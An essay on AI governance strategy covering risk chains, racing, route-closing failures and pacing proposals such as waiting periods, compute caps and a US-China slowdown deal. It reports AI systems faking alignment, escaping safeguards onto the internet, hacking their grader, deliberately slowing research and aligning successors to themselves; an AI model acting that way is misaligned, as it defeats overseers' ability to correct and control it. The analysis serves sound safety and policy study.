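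Whether a good outcome requires a chain of successes depends on what causes disaster. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* contrasts two views of this. Carlsmith (2021) treated a catastrophe from power-seeking AI as something that happens only if six conditions all hold, so preventing any one of them would be enough to avoid it. Nate Soares (2022) treated it as something that any of several conditions could cause, which means people have to prevent them all. Two planners who agree about the individual dangers could therefore disagree a lot about the overall odds.

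*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that listing alternatives can also exaggerate the chance of success. If the plan above had five backup routes, each with an independent 20% chance of working, there would be a 67% chance that at least one worked, and the total chance of success would rise to about 82%. But all five might need a government that can enforce its own laws. If the main plan failed for lack of one, the backups would fail too.

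Multiplying the probabilities of stages gives the right answer if every stage is necessary and the probabilities are properly conditional, so Yudkowsky's advice never to reason in stages goes too far. One of his examples was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people for later revival, will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional, and that he had left out other routes because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. A commenter added that the best forecasters in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, routinely broke questions down this way.

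A chain also shows where success at one milestone can't make up for failure at another. If a good outcome requires safe human-level AI, and the chance of getting it is only 30%, even the best economic policy can't raise the chance of a good outcome above 30%. I trust that conclusion much more than a figure like 0.448.

### Which change comes first?

The example put safe human-level AI before the economic transition, but the transition could come first. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) describes three paths that lead to different priorities.

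In a "silent intelligence explosion", AI has modest effects until a breakthrough leads rapidly to superintelligence, which arrives in a world much like today's. On this path, people should prepare to automate safety research, and perhaps to coordinate a slowdown in development at the critical time. Much of the preparation for other changes could wait until superintelligence can help with it.

In a "turbocharged economy", the economic milestone comes first and affects everything after it. AI agents speed up growth in many industries and large numbers of people lose their jobs, while society learns by trial and error how to handle agents of roughly human level. The intelligence explosion starts later, possibly under very different governments. Forethought thinks an early boom could leave people richer, more familiar with AI and more willing to pay for safety. It could also create a growing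 unemployed class, let small elites make the important decisions out of sight, and produce new technologies that set off wars.

On the third path, "epistemics first", AI changes how people find information, make decisions and coordinate before it changes much else. Leaders who used good systems would understand their situation far better than anyone can now, and large-scale agreements that seem hopeless today might become possible. But if the systems misled their users, people would face the later dangers with worse judgement than they have now.

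The silent path is the most dangerous, but Forethought finds neither of two arguments for preparing only for it very convincing. The first is that AI may progress too fast for anything else to change first. However, technology rarely advances in big jumps, and existing systems already seem close to what other transformations would need. The second is that safety work may matter most in a world where few other people have noticed the problem. But people who care about safety often aren't well placed to help if everything happens suddenly.

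The evidence from 2026 supports the silent path a bit more than Forethought did. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, while American payroll data showed no widespread job losses. AI research may be changing faster than the rest of the economy, which is the order Kokotajlo complained about.

The order of the milestones isn't fixed. Forethought suggests speeding up technologies that would help with later problems, such as tools for coordination, and encouraging people to adopt them early. It also argues that people today should often work on the early changes, because these are easier to predict and nobody later will have the chance to work on them. Later problems may get attention from many more people and huge amounts of AI labour. The exceptions are later problems whose solutions take a long time to prepare, such as tax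 reform, which need work now.

Even these paths are simplifications, because different kinds of work go through separate transitions. At first people do better than AI. Then teams of people and AI do better than either alone, and eventually the people may add nothing. Chess has gone through all three stages. Programming is somewhere in the middle, and running a company has hardly started. Some fields might skip the middle stage or never leave it.

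AI will therefore reach human level at different tasks at different times. If alignment research reaches the middle stage well before AI can do capabilities research by itself, people will have powerful help while their own judgement still matters. If negotiation reaches that stage early, governments might use AI to work out agreements before they need them most. If persuasion comes first, AI could help spread an ideology that treats handing power to machines as a virtue, and safety researchers might then find that nobody wants what they have made.

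The economic milestone covers hundreds of these transitions. Nurses could lose their jobs ten years after call centre workers, so a government might be dealing with the nurses' job losses when AI companies are close to superintelligence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns of consequential, hard-to-reverse decisions "in rapid succession", and the officials handling the job losses may have to make many of them.

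### Three barriers to winning a race

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a government would defeat its own purpose if it tried to avoid these problems by building superintelligence before its rivals and sorting out the rest afterwards. For the sake of argument, the paper accepts the assumptions of those who support an American race with China, namely that the first country with superintelligence gets a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. Under these assumptions, the winner would have to get past three barriers, one after another.

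The first is war. If superintelligence could disable a rival's nuclear deterrent, the rival would have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished. The leader might avoid an attack if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, but then it wouldn't have to race them. It might keep the project secret, but even the Manhattan Project leaked, and huge data centres are hard to hide. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win, but then the race would be too close to leave time for caution.

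A race for a decisive advantage would also raise the risk of losing control of AI. To give one country such an advantage, AI would probably have to improve too fast for other countries to catch up. That would leave researchers very little time to develop new methods of control, and the race would already have drawn people and money away from their work.

Concentration of power is the last barrier. Whoever controlled the system would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones. A small group that had built it quickly and in secret could stage a coup, so democracy would depend on that group's goodwill.

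The barriers make one another harder to overcome. Secrecy might protect the project from attack, but it would also keep courts and voters from supervising it. Suppose a careful project had an 80% chance of getting past each of the three barriers, or about 51% overall. If secrecy and speed raised the chance of avoiding war to 90% but lowered the other two chances to 60% and 70%, the total would fall to about 38%. These numbers are also invented, but they show how a government could become more likely to avoid war and still be less likely to achieve a worthwhile outcome.

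Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* can expect 10*p* points from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. It should hold back if *p* is more than one in nine, so even quite imperfect inspections might give it enough confidence to do so.

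The result depends on leaders believing in the barriers. If a president thought winning alone was worth 12 points instead of 2, racing would be the better choice whatever the other country did. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that he didn't see how anyone could persuade authoritarian countries to stop, given the value of the technology and the lack of any meaningful way to enforce a deal.

Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a rational government races despite knowing the danger. The United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. An agreement that reduced the 20% to less than 10% would reverse the decision.

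## How failing one checkpoint can close later routes

Anyone who multiplies the chances of several milestones is treating a failure at any of them as the end of the plan. Some failures do end it, but after others people lose time and money and try again. A failure closes a route when people can no longer reach a good outcome that was possible before. If a company loses control of an AI system and switches it off the same afternoon, the earlier routes stay open, but most of them close if the system has already disabled everyone who could switch it off.

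A route can also become so unlikely that it hardly matters if it is still possible in principle. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore defines its "grand challenges" by expected value. A development counts as one if decisions about it change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1% of the difference in value between immediate, painless extinction and a civilisation in which morally motivated people work together for the best outcome. A global dictatorship is a grand challenge even if a revolution might overthrow it, because one very probably won't.

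### How routes close

An AI takeover is the clearest case of one failure closing later routes. Developers can usually withdraw a faulty model, but MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that by the time anyone noticed a model had only pretended to be aligned, it could have made many copies of itself and compromised the systems meant to shut it down.

An AI's escape doesn't by itself decide who wins. Kokotajlo's team has run about 100 tabletop exercises in which players act as governments, companies and AI systems. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a situation that came up about four times. A rogue AI hides from the police on ordinary laptops, moving between groups of them, while an international coalition holds most of the world's computing power. The AI is the smartest mind on the planet but has too few chips to do much research. The exercises ran out of time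 before it was clear who would win.

A misaligned system could also close later routes without escaping, if developers let it help build the next model. In AI 2027, the earlier scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, a system called Agent-4 designs its successor to serve Agent-4 instead of the company. Switching off Agent-4 afterwards wouldn't help much, because a stronger system would already be working toward Agent-4's goals. This only works if the AI can align its successor with its own goals. In one of the exercises, the misaligned AIs couldn't, so they deliberately slowed their research while their human managers told them to go faster.

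People could entrench themselves in a similar way. Lock-in is a state of affairs, good or bad, that becomes very hard to reverse. Past regimes have struggled to achieve it, partly because their supporters change their minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a future regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies, so that the workforce's loyalty never weakened. In *AGI and lock-in* (2022), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that advanced AI would make it technically feasible to preserve detailed values and build institutions that competently pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

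Solving alignment doesn't prevent this and may help the rulers, because they need AI that obeys. In another of Kokotajlo's exercises, the AIs were aligned, but the American president became a dictator and agreed with Xi Jinping to divide the world between them. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson doubts that such rule could last forever, because even a power that dominated Earth would eventually face competition from alien civilisations, though only in roughly a billion years.

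Other routes can close without a disaster. Machine-learning researchers can currently influence AI companies by choosing where to work. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that they form a "union of concerned computer scientists" and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain red lines. Once AI does their research, a strike would achieve very little. Kulveit and colleagues argue that workers in general may lose their bargaining power too. It would be much easier to win a legal right to a share of AI profits while employers still need people.

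A developer also can't recover model weights that it has published or that thieves have copied, though it can stop running the model on its own computers. The danger may even grow, because a technique discovered two years later could make the old model more capable. But by then defenders will have newer models, which can find and repair the flaws that the old one would exploit. This defense works better for software than for biology. Kokotajlo thinks misuse by weak actors is mostly manageable, except for bioweapons, where attackers may have the advantage over defenders.

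Finally, growing computing power can close a route even while everyone keeps to an agreement. If governments stop AI from improving its own software but companies keep building data centres, anyone who later breaks the agreement will have far more chips to use.

### What can wait for superintelligence

Aligned superintelligence may not repair most of this damage. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against an "all or nothing" view, in which people either fail to align AI and lose everything, or succeed and let it solve the rest. They do accept that some preparation can wait. For instance, they think nanotechnology and technology for reshaping people's preferences will probably come late, so they see limited value in preparing for either now, though a few people should understand them.

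Other problems can't be put off because they come first. AI might become able to disrupt public debate before anyone can use it to manage the disruption. People could probably also seize power with AI's help before AI could seize it alone, since a takeover is easier with accomplices who already have some power.

Some problems that arise late can only be solved early. The last significant treaty on outer space has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged, and in 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements by around 2027. Diplomats may write the next rules with asteroid mining in mind, and those rules might still be in force when companies can send probes to other stars.

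Time lags also close off options. Presidents and chief executives usually serve for years, and replacing them can take months. If AI progress suddenly becomes very fast, most of the people in charge will be those who already held the job.

The best time to agree on sharing power is before anyone knows who will have it. If one country has an 80% chance of winning everything and its rival has 20%, they could agree instead that each will get a share equal to its chance of winning. Their expected shares stay the same, but the first fifth of an enormous fortune does a country far more good than the last fifth. If the value of a share is its square root, a guaranteed 20% is worth 0.45 to the weaker country, compared with 0.2 for the gamble. A guaranteed 80% is worth 0.89 to the favourite, compared with 0.8, so both gain by agreeing. Once the favourite has won, though, it can keep everything, which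 is worth 1, and has no selfish reason to accept 0.89.

An early agreement helps only if it still binds the winner later. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such a commitment credible is very hard, though they think AI might help.

Postponing a decision can also keep a route open. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest an agreement, at least temporarily, not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System without widespread approval. They calculate that launching a one-kilogram probe to each of the roughly 10 billion reachable galaxies, at 99% of the speed of light, would take less energy than the Sun gives off in a minute. Settlers could probably defend a star system more easily than others could attack it, so the first claims might be permanent. If everyone waited, superintelligence could help people work out a fair division before settlement began.

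### What recovery is worth

The chance of recovering from a failure affects both the odds of the whole plan and the value of each step. In the invented example, people have a 70% chance of getting safe human-level AI and, if they do, a 64% chance of completing the rest of the plan. If failing at the first step closes every other route, the overall chance of success stays at 44.8% (0.7 × 0.64). If people who fail still have a 30% chance of reaching a good outcome some other way, the total rises by 9 percentage points (0.3 × 0.3) to 53.8%.

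Raising the chance of passing the first step from 70% to 80% adds 6.4 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome if failure is final, but only 3.4 if people have a 30% chance of recovering. The gain is 0.1 × (0.64 − *r*), where 0.64 is the chance of a good outcome after passing and *r* is the chance after failing. A checkpoint therefore matters only to the extent that failing it lowers the chance of a good outcome.

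An average chance of recovery can combine failures of very different severity. The 30% chance of failure might consist of a 10% chance of an AI takeover, from which nobody recovers, and a 20% chance of a serious accident that leaves people with a 45% chance of success. The average chance of recovery is still 30%. Containment that turned every takeover into a serious accident would add 4.5 points to the overall chance of success. A training method that prevented half of the accidents would add only 1.9 points, even though, unlike containment, it would make failure less likely.

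### Which failures people could repair

A rough ranking, from the easiest failure to repair to the hardest, might look like this:

| Failure | How people might recover | What would make it permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Stockpiled computing power | Switch off or destroy the chips | Someone uses them to build superintelligence first |
| Published or stolen weights | Improve defences faster than attackers improve the model | An attack that has no good defence, such as an engineered pandemic |
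| Lost bargaining power | Win back a share through elections and courts | Rulers stop obeying either |
| Misaligned successors | Go back to an older model and train again | Nobody notices until the successor is in control |
| An entrenched group | Revolt, or wait for the rulers to fall out | A loyal automated army and police force |
| AI takeover | Shut the system down while it still depends on people | It can run power stations and chip factories by itself |

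Most of these failures are partial at first. A company that discovers a misaligned successor in testing loses only a few months of work, and a country whose workers have lost their bargaining power may still hold fair elections for decades.

A small failure may even open a new route. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Nate Soares doubts that Plan A would work as written, but thinks it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut down AI development altogether, the outcome he prefers. Mowshowitz thinks the plan has some but limited room to recover from failures.

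MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* also leaves a lot open. He expects the variance in the value of the future, which measures how widely possible futures differ in value, to fall by about a third this century, leaving about two-thirds. He expects most of the fall to come from events other than extinction or AI takeover, though he isn't confident that these events will happen. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* lists some of them, including the first immortal beings and people's ability to alter themselves in lasting ways.

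The main weakness in the case for repair is that a failure may damage what people need to repair it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect success at different challenges to be correlated, because a society that reasons well is less likely to mishandle any of them. Poor reasoning can likewise cause several failures. For example, a government that relies on misleading AI advice may not notice that its welfare system has stopped working.

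Recovering from a failed checkpoint also takes time. Robert F. Kennedy later thought that deciding within 24 hours during the Cuban missile crisis would have led to a course "filled with far more risks". In Kokotajlo's exercises, leaders often change their minds completely after an incident such as an AI escaping from a data centre, and then cooperate to shut everything down, but they are usually too late.

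### Mutually Assured Compute Destruction

Plan A is meant to allow recovery if it fails. Under Plan A, the United States and China would agree to hold back AI software from about 2030 while companies kept building data centres. This would give safety researchers more computing power, but it would also make a later race much faster. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that the world's computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would therefore take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day if it broke down in 2040.

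The safeguard is Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. Each country would build its new data centres where the other could destroy them without much bloodshed, so the American ones might be in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would also need regular codes from the rival country to keep working. If the deal broke down, both countries would lose the new data centres and return to roughly the computing power they had before.

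Some of Forethought's objections are practical. Inspectors might need days to detect a violation, by which time the intelligence explosion could be over. A violator could also copy its weights and new algorithms elsewhere just before losing its data centres, and start the next race well ahead.

The most serious objection is that the victim of cheating might not want to retaliate. Nuclear deterrence works because a country that launches missiles expects missiles in return. Here, the same fear would discourage the victim from punishing the cheat. If the United States broke the deal, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or keep its data centres and race. Attacking would also put China further behind. In 2040 it would have a little over half as much computing power as the United States, but only a tenth as much if both had to fall back on the chips they had put in storage.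 China would also have to destroy America's chip factories and robots, which could otherwise quickly replace the data centres, and expect to lose its own, which by then would mean the loss of most of the physical economy.

Kokotajlo replies in the interview that the losses are meant to be huge, because countries should destroy data centres only to stop something they fear even more. He concedes that they might not destroy them when they should. A new American president might let companies build superintelligence after some real progress on alignment, and other governments might decide that things will probably be fine. Kokotajlo thinks this would still be safer than today's race, since everyone would have had years to study the evidence and nobody would have found it alarming enough to act.

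That is only partly convincing. A government may hold back because the danger looks small, but it may also do so because an election is coming or because it can't reach a decision in a day. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes the related complaint that Plan A describes the stalemate in detail but contains almost no decision-making procedures.

Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval, which would make the threat much more believable. But a false alarm could then wreck most of the world's industry. People would also be handing an enormous decision to AI, even though the plan is meant to keep AI under human control.

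Whether Plan A is still a good bet depends on how dangerous the world would be without it. To illustrate with invented numbers, the chance of catastrophe might be 5% if the deal holds and 80% if it breaks down and a very fast race follows. If the chance of catastrophe without a deal is 50%, signing reduces the danger as long as the chance of a breakdown is below 60%. If the chance of catastrophe without a deal is only 10%, the chance of a breakdown must be below about 7% for signing to help.

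Forethought leans towards starting instead by banning new chips and letting software improve slowly. There would then be no stockpile of chips to race with, and new data centres take time to build. Governments could also allow more chips later, whereas they would be very reluctant to destroy chips they already had. Kokotajlo calls this a reasonable alternative, but objects that "you can't really uninvent algorithms". More chips would also let developers use safer methods that need ten times as much computing power.

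Both versions would be hard to reverse, because governments might not want to destroy chips and couldn't destroy an algorithm. Forethought isn't sure which approach is safer overall. Its argument for starting with software is strongest if governments don't yet know whether they would carry out the threat, because they could find out before there was much to destroy.

### When caution closes a route

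Governments can also close a route by being too careful. In a 2026 working paper on when to build superintelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might decide it had been pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would have been useful. A strong apparatus for enforcing it could push the world towards totalitarianism. A brief moratorium could also harden into a permanent ban, so that nobody ever got the benefits of superintelligence.

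The risk that a pause will outlast its purpose depends on who imposes it. When a leading company pauses to take extra precautions, the pause ends once a competitor catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if it comes from a political movement that has stigmatised the idea of superintelligence. Bostrom thinks a tightly enforced global ban is more likely to become permanent, because development couldn't continue anywhere.

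Even people who want a pause to end might keep extending it. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps putting it off. This could happen even if everyone is rational. If the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy, they have time to wait for the benefits of superintelligence, and by the time they are old, others with the same reasons to wait may have replaced them.

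Kokotajlo worries that a complete shutdown wouldn't last. In roughly two of his ten or so exercises that began with plans for a deal like Plan A, governments cut the computing power for AI so severely that researchers made little progress on alignment for several years. Then a new administration removed the limits, development sped up, and misaligned AIs took over.

Measures that keep a pause from collapsing can also make it harder to end, because an agreement that no single country can break also prevents any single country from leaving. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a global government set up to manage AI might last an extremely long time, because it would have no rivals and could use AI to preserve its constitution.

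These dangers are real, but their severity depends on how much a government has to control. States have restricted nuclear materials for decades without becoming totalitarian, and Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress will be in large data centres, which are fairly easy to find. Enforcement may become harder during a very long pause. If researchers kept improving algorithms until dangerous AI could run on consumer hardware, governments would have to monitor everyone's computers or give up enforcing the pause.

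## How development could be held at a checkpoint

No AI developer has yet had the chance to pause for too long. The two main pauses of 2026 were by companies acting alone. OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around its security safeguards and onto the internet, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Anthropic announced a delay in November. Both companies were pacing AI, which means deliberately delaying when they reach a given level of capability.

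### Anthropic's six weeks

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic would postpone its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. The company wanted better alignment and protection for its model weights before it built anything stronger. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if its safety progress by January isn't good enough, which makes the delay a checkpoint.

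Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to work on alignment, security and monitoring. It had already moved dozens. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and it limited its own use of one model while it ran more tests.

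Amodei calls the six-week delay very substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that it will push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though they suspect that their model slightly understates the effect. Their estimate is much shorter than six weeks because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay. By January the company will have six more weeks of ideas to put into the training run, so the AI model could come out a month late but be more capable, leaving the date of dangerous AI almost unchanged.

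Outsiders can't easily judge whether Anthropic has satisfied itself. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader wonders whether the company had just finished pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replies that somebody inside would probably expose a fake pause. The METR team now working inside Anthropic could also check, since Amodei considers verifying such promises a large part of embedded evaluators' job.

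In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks why the industry should police itself and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is currently winning the race. Self-interest explains Amodei's calls for regulation better than it explains the delay. A leader has something to gain from rules that preserve the current order, but a delay that only Anthropic observes lets its rivals catch up.

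### Approval by safety case

Amodei first made the case for slowing down in September, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second is the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

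Amodei thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. Studying the alignment of those models would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from them. An extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could therefore greatly reduce the danger.

The November essay proposes laws to gain some of that time. A company would assess the risks whenever it started to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model. The government could block training or deployment if a model crossed a capability threshold and the company's safety and security hadn't improved to match.

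Such a rule is attractive because it slows companies down only when there is a reason to. A company may continue if it can show its model is safe, which gives it a strong incentive to do the safety work. In the strict version, the company submits a safety case, outside auditors examine it, and development stops if they aren't convinced. The auditors then have to check that development has stopped, which means knowing what all of the company's computers are doing.

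Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, which the AI Futures Project published on the same day as Amodei's essay, argues against relying on this mechanism. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of great harm is safe, so auditors would have to rely on judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover expects companies to carry on dangerously, "but now with a stamp of approval".

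Westover also imagines a magic box that could always tell whether deploying a model would cause direct harm. Even with such a box, a rule that only blocked harmful deployments would be a mistake:

- A thief could steal a dangerous model, or the recipe for making one, before the company had deployed anything.
- Stopping only near the danger is like driving towards a cliff and planning to brake close to the edge. The driver may know exactly where the edge is and still find that the brakes are weaker than expected.
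- Other companies and countries have little reason to believe a promise to stop later. A company that slows down now shows that it means it.
- Companies would have a reason to avoid releasing models, or running tests in which a model might misbehave, so the public would know less about what AI can do.

The AI Futures Project was more positive about risk assessment in *How to pace the US frontier*, which treats it as the best regime in principle, though one that would take longer to prepare. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate how much existential risk each company would cause over the coming months, and the government would set a maximum.

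In the project's worked example, AI development at full speed carries a 75% risk of an irreversible AI takeover, and regulation lowers this to 40%. With three companies, the 40% risk works out to roughly 1% per company per month. The project admits this is an enormous risk to permit. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours.

A monthly limit on risk also allows more total risk the longer the dangerous period lasts. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would reach a combined risk of 40% after about 17 months. If the rule slowed them enough to stretch the dangerous period to 30 months, the same limit would allow a combined risk of about 60%. The government would have to tighten the monthly limit as the rule slowed development, or set one limit for the whole period.

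Under a good risk limit, companies would still get credit for safety measures that don't count under simpler rules, such as a speed limit. For example, a company could lower its estimated risk by switching to a safer method that needs ten times as much computing power, or by withdrawing a model it had caught trying to pass on its goals to its successor.

So the disagreement is largely about whether assessors are good enough yet. For now Westover has the better argument, because models often suspect they are being tested and nobody can reliably correct for that. But Amodei's proposal also includes a speed limit, so it doesn't depend entirely on the assessors.

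### Waiting periods

Amodei's speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen. During that time a company couldn't use a significantly more capable new model to improve future models. It could still sell the model, so the public would often get access before the company's own researchers did. The wait would also delay when an AI could sabotage AI research or shape its successor.

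Inspectors would have to decide whether a model's work counted as AI research, which is harder for some tasks than others. They would also have to watch for ways around the rule, such as a company having an outside firm do research with the new model and share the results, or using a rival's newest model instead of its own.

The delay is modest because research continues during the wait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the new model would make research twice as fast as people working alone, while the previous model makes it 1.8 times as fast. In a 60-day wait, the company does 108 days' worth of research instead of 120. Once it can use the new model, it makes up the difference in six days. If the previous model had been no help, catching up would have taken 30 days.

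A waiting period therefore matters most when each model is much better than the last, which is also when progress is most dangerous. People who doubt that AI will accelerate its own development should have little objection to the rule, because they would expect it to slow progress very little.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the proposal with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Both delays are much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

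Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this absurdly short. He had compared the September essay to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 when the only safe thing is to stop. After the November essay, he changed the driver's reduced speed from 50 to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach the dangerous stage. Even if every wait delayed Anthropic by the full 14 days, the total delay would be only 84 days.

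Lifland views the experiment more favorably. He thinks that if Anthropic continued it, it would delay the automation of AI research and office work by a few weeks, which is small but not negligible, and would also give the company practice. The AI Futures Project has suggested a much longer wait of nine months, and Westover would accept six months as a stopgap.

A company could also get around a rule that covers only "significantly" better models by improving its model in many small steps and arguing that none of them was significant. Lifland's estimates of the delay assume that the rule covers every improvement, however small, so a real law might delay development less.

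### Caps on computing power

A cap limits the share of a company's computing power that it may use to make AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a cap and a way to check compliance. The company would log every job that runs on its chips, including how many hours it took and what it was for. It would then sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable, publish the totals, and let an independent auditor verify them.

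In their example, a company starts by using 64% of its computing power for capabilities research, 19% for serving customers and 4% for research that doesn't improve capabilities, such as some safety work. After the change, capabilities research gets 19%, customers get 51% and the other research gets 11%. Some of the rest goes to filters against misuse, and some of the chips are idle.

The source of the extra computing power for safety matters a great deal, because moving it out of capabilities research gives safety researchers more time as well as more resources. In the example, the company uses 16 times as much computing power for capabilities research as for the other research before the change, and less than twice as much afterwards. If it had taken the extra seven points from customers instead, the ratio would still be almost six to one, capabilities research would continue at full speed,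 and the company would have less revenue.

The hardest part is separating safety research from capabilities research. Research on how to make a model follow instructions can make it both safer and more useful, and companies have an incentive to call such work safety research. *How to pace the US frontier* proposes a clever way around this. Companies would have to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety and publish almost everything they did with that share. A company could still use it for capabilities research, but it would be paying for work that also benefited its rivals.

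Companies won't want to run safety experiments on secret production code if publication requires them to reveal it. The project would therefore start with a minimum of about 5%, exempt some code, and raise the share to about 25% once the system worked. It would also require companies to use perhaps 70% of their computing power to serve customers. A requirement of 100% would amount to a pause, and the government could impose it quickly.

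Serving customers can help a company's research too. It might train on records of what its models did for customers, or buy data that an outside firm had generated with those models. The project would ban both. Hidden computers are a bigger problem, and they threaten nearly every kind of pacing. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company can evade a waiting period, a training ban or a safety requirement by using chips that the auditors don't know about. Auditors therefore need a full inventory of the chips as well as a record of what the known ones are doing.

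Lifland also explains why delaying the largest training runs isn't enough. If researchers keep finding better methods in the meantime, the unused improvements accumulate. The next training run may then produce a sudden jump in capabilities, and a foreign government might steal the improvements before anyone has used them. A cap on all capabilities research slows this accumulation.

A constant cap isn't ideal either. *How to pace the US frontier* argues that most of the delay it creates comes while AI is still fairly weak, and that extra time would be more useful later, when the risks are greater and AI can do more of the safety research.

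The AI Futures Project's estimates for the different measures are:

| Measure | Estimated delay | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive | Other research continues |
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research and 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work | The company keeps to it throughout the takeoff |
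| 60 to 90 day waiting period | About 2 months for full automation of AI research and 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all white-collar work | It starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement |
| 15% cap on capabilities research | About a year for the intelligence explosion | It starts in January 2027 |

The figures for the first three measures are medians, and Lifland warns that the waiting periods are highly uncertain. Larsen and Dean call theirs a rough estimate and aren't very confident in any detail of the proposal. All of the estimates come from one organisation that wants a much longer slowdown. Still, the differences are large enough to suggest that a cap that cuts capabilities research to less than a quarter of its former share should do far more than a short wait during which research continues almost as before.

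Larsen and Dean don't think even a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to negotiate something that lasts longer.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's proposal for holding AI development at a checkpoint is Plan A, a multi-stage slowdown deal between the United States and China. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls a joint system of AI regulation the plan's linchpin.

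First, the two governments agree to stop the race and convert their AI chips so that the chips can run existing models but not train new ones. The conversion is quick in the scenario because engineers have prepared for it. Without preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its chips for a while.

Training then resumes under joint rules. Several companies in several countries slowly make their models more capable. All AI research is public, which makes cheating easier to spot and gives companies less reason to look for better algorithms. The governments hold back progress in algorithms, so most of the improvement comes from using more chips.

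In the mid-2030s, development stops at top-expert-dominating AI, which can do nearly all white-collar work. Rodriguez and Cox describe these systems as like humans but cheaper and faster, with a population that doubles once or twice a year. They already provide a huge amount of labour, which can go into alignment research and better institutions while people can still stop. Superintelligence follows in 2040.

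Inspectors would check what happens inside the declared data centres and look for undeclared ones. The monitoring hardware would add an estimated 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. A secret project using smuggled chips probably couldn't keep up with the public projects.

They give Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening, though Kokotajlo has since changed his estimate, as he explained on a Lawfare podcast. Even if Plan A happens, he puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. If the risk without it were 75%, as in the project's example of development at full speed, a 5% chance of Plan A would lower the overall risk only to 72%, and a 20% chance would lower it to 63%, with most of the remaining risk coming from scenarios in which governments never signed.

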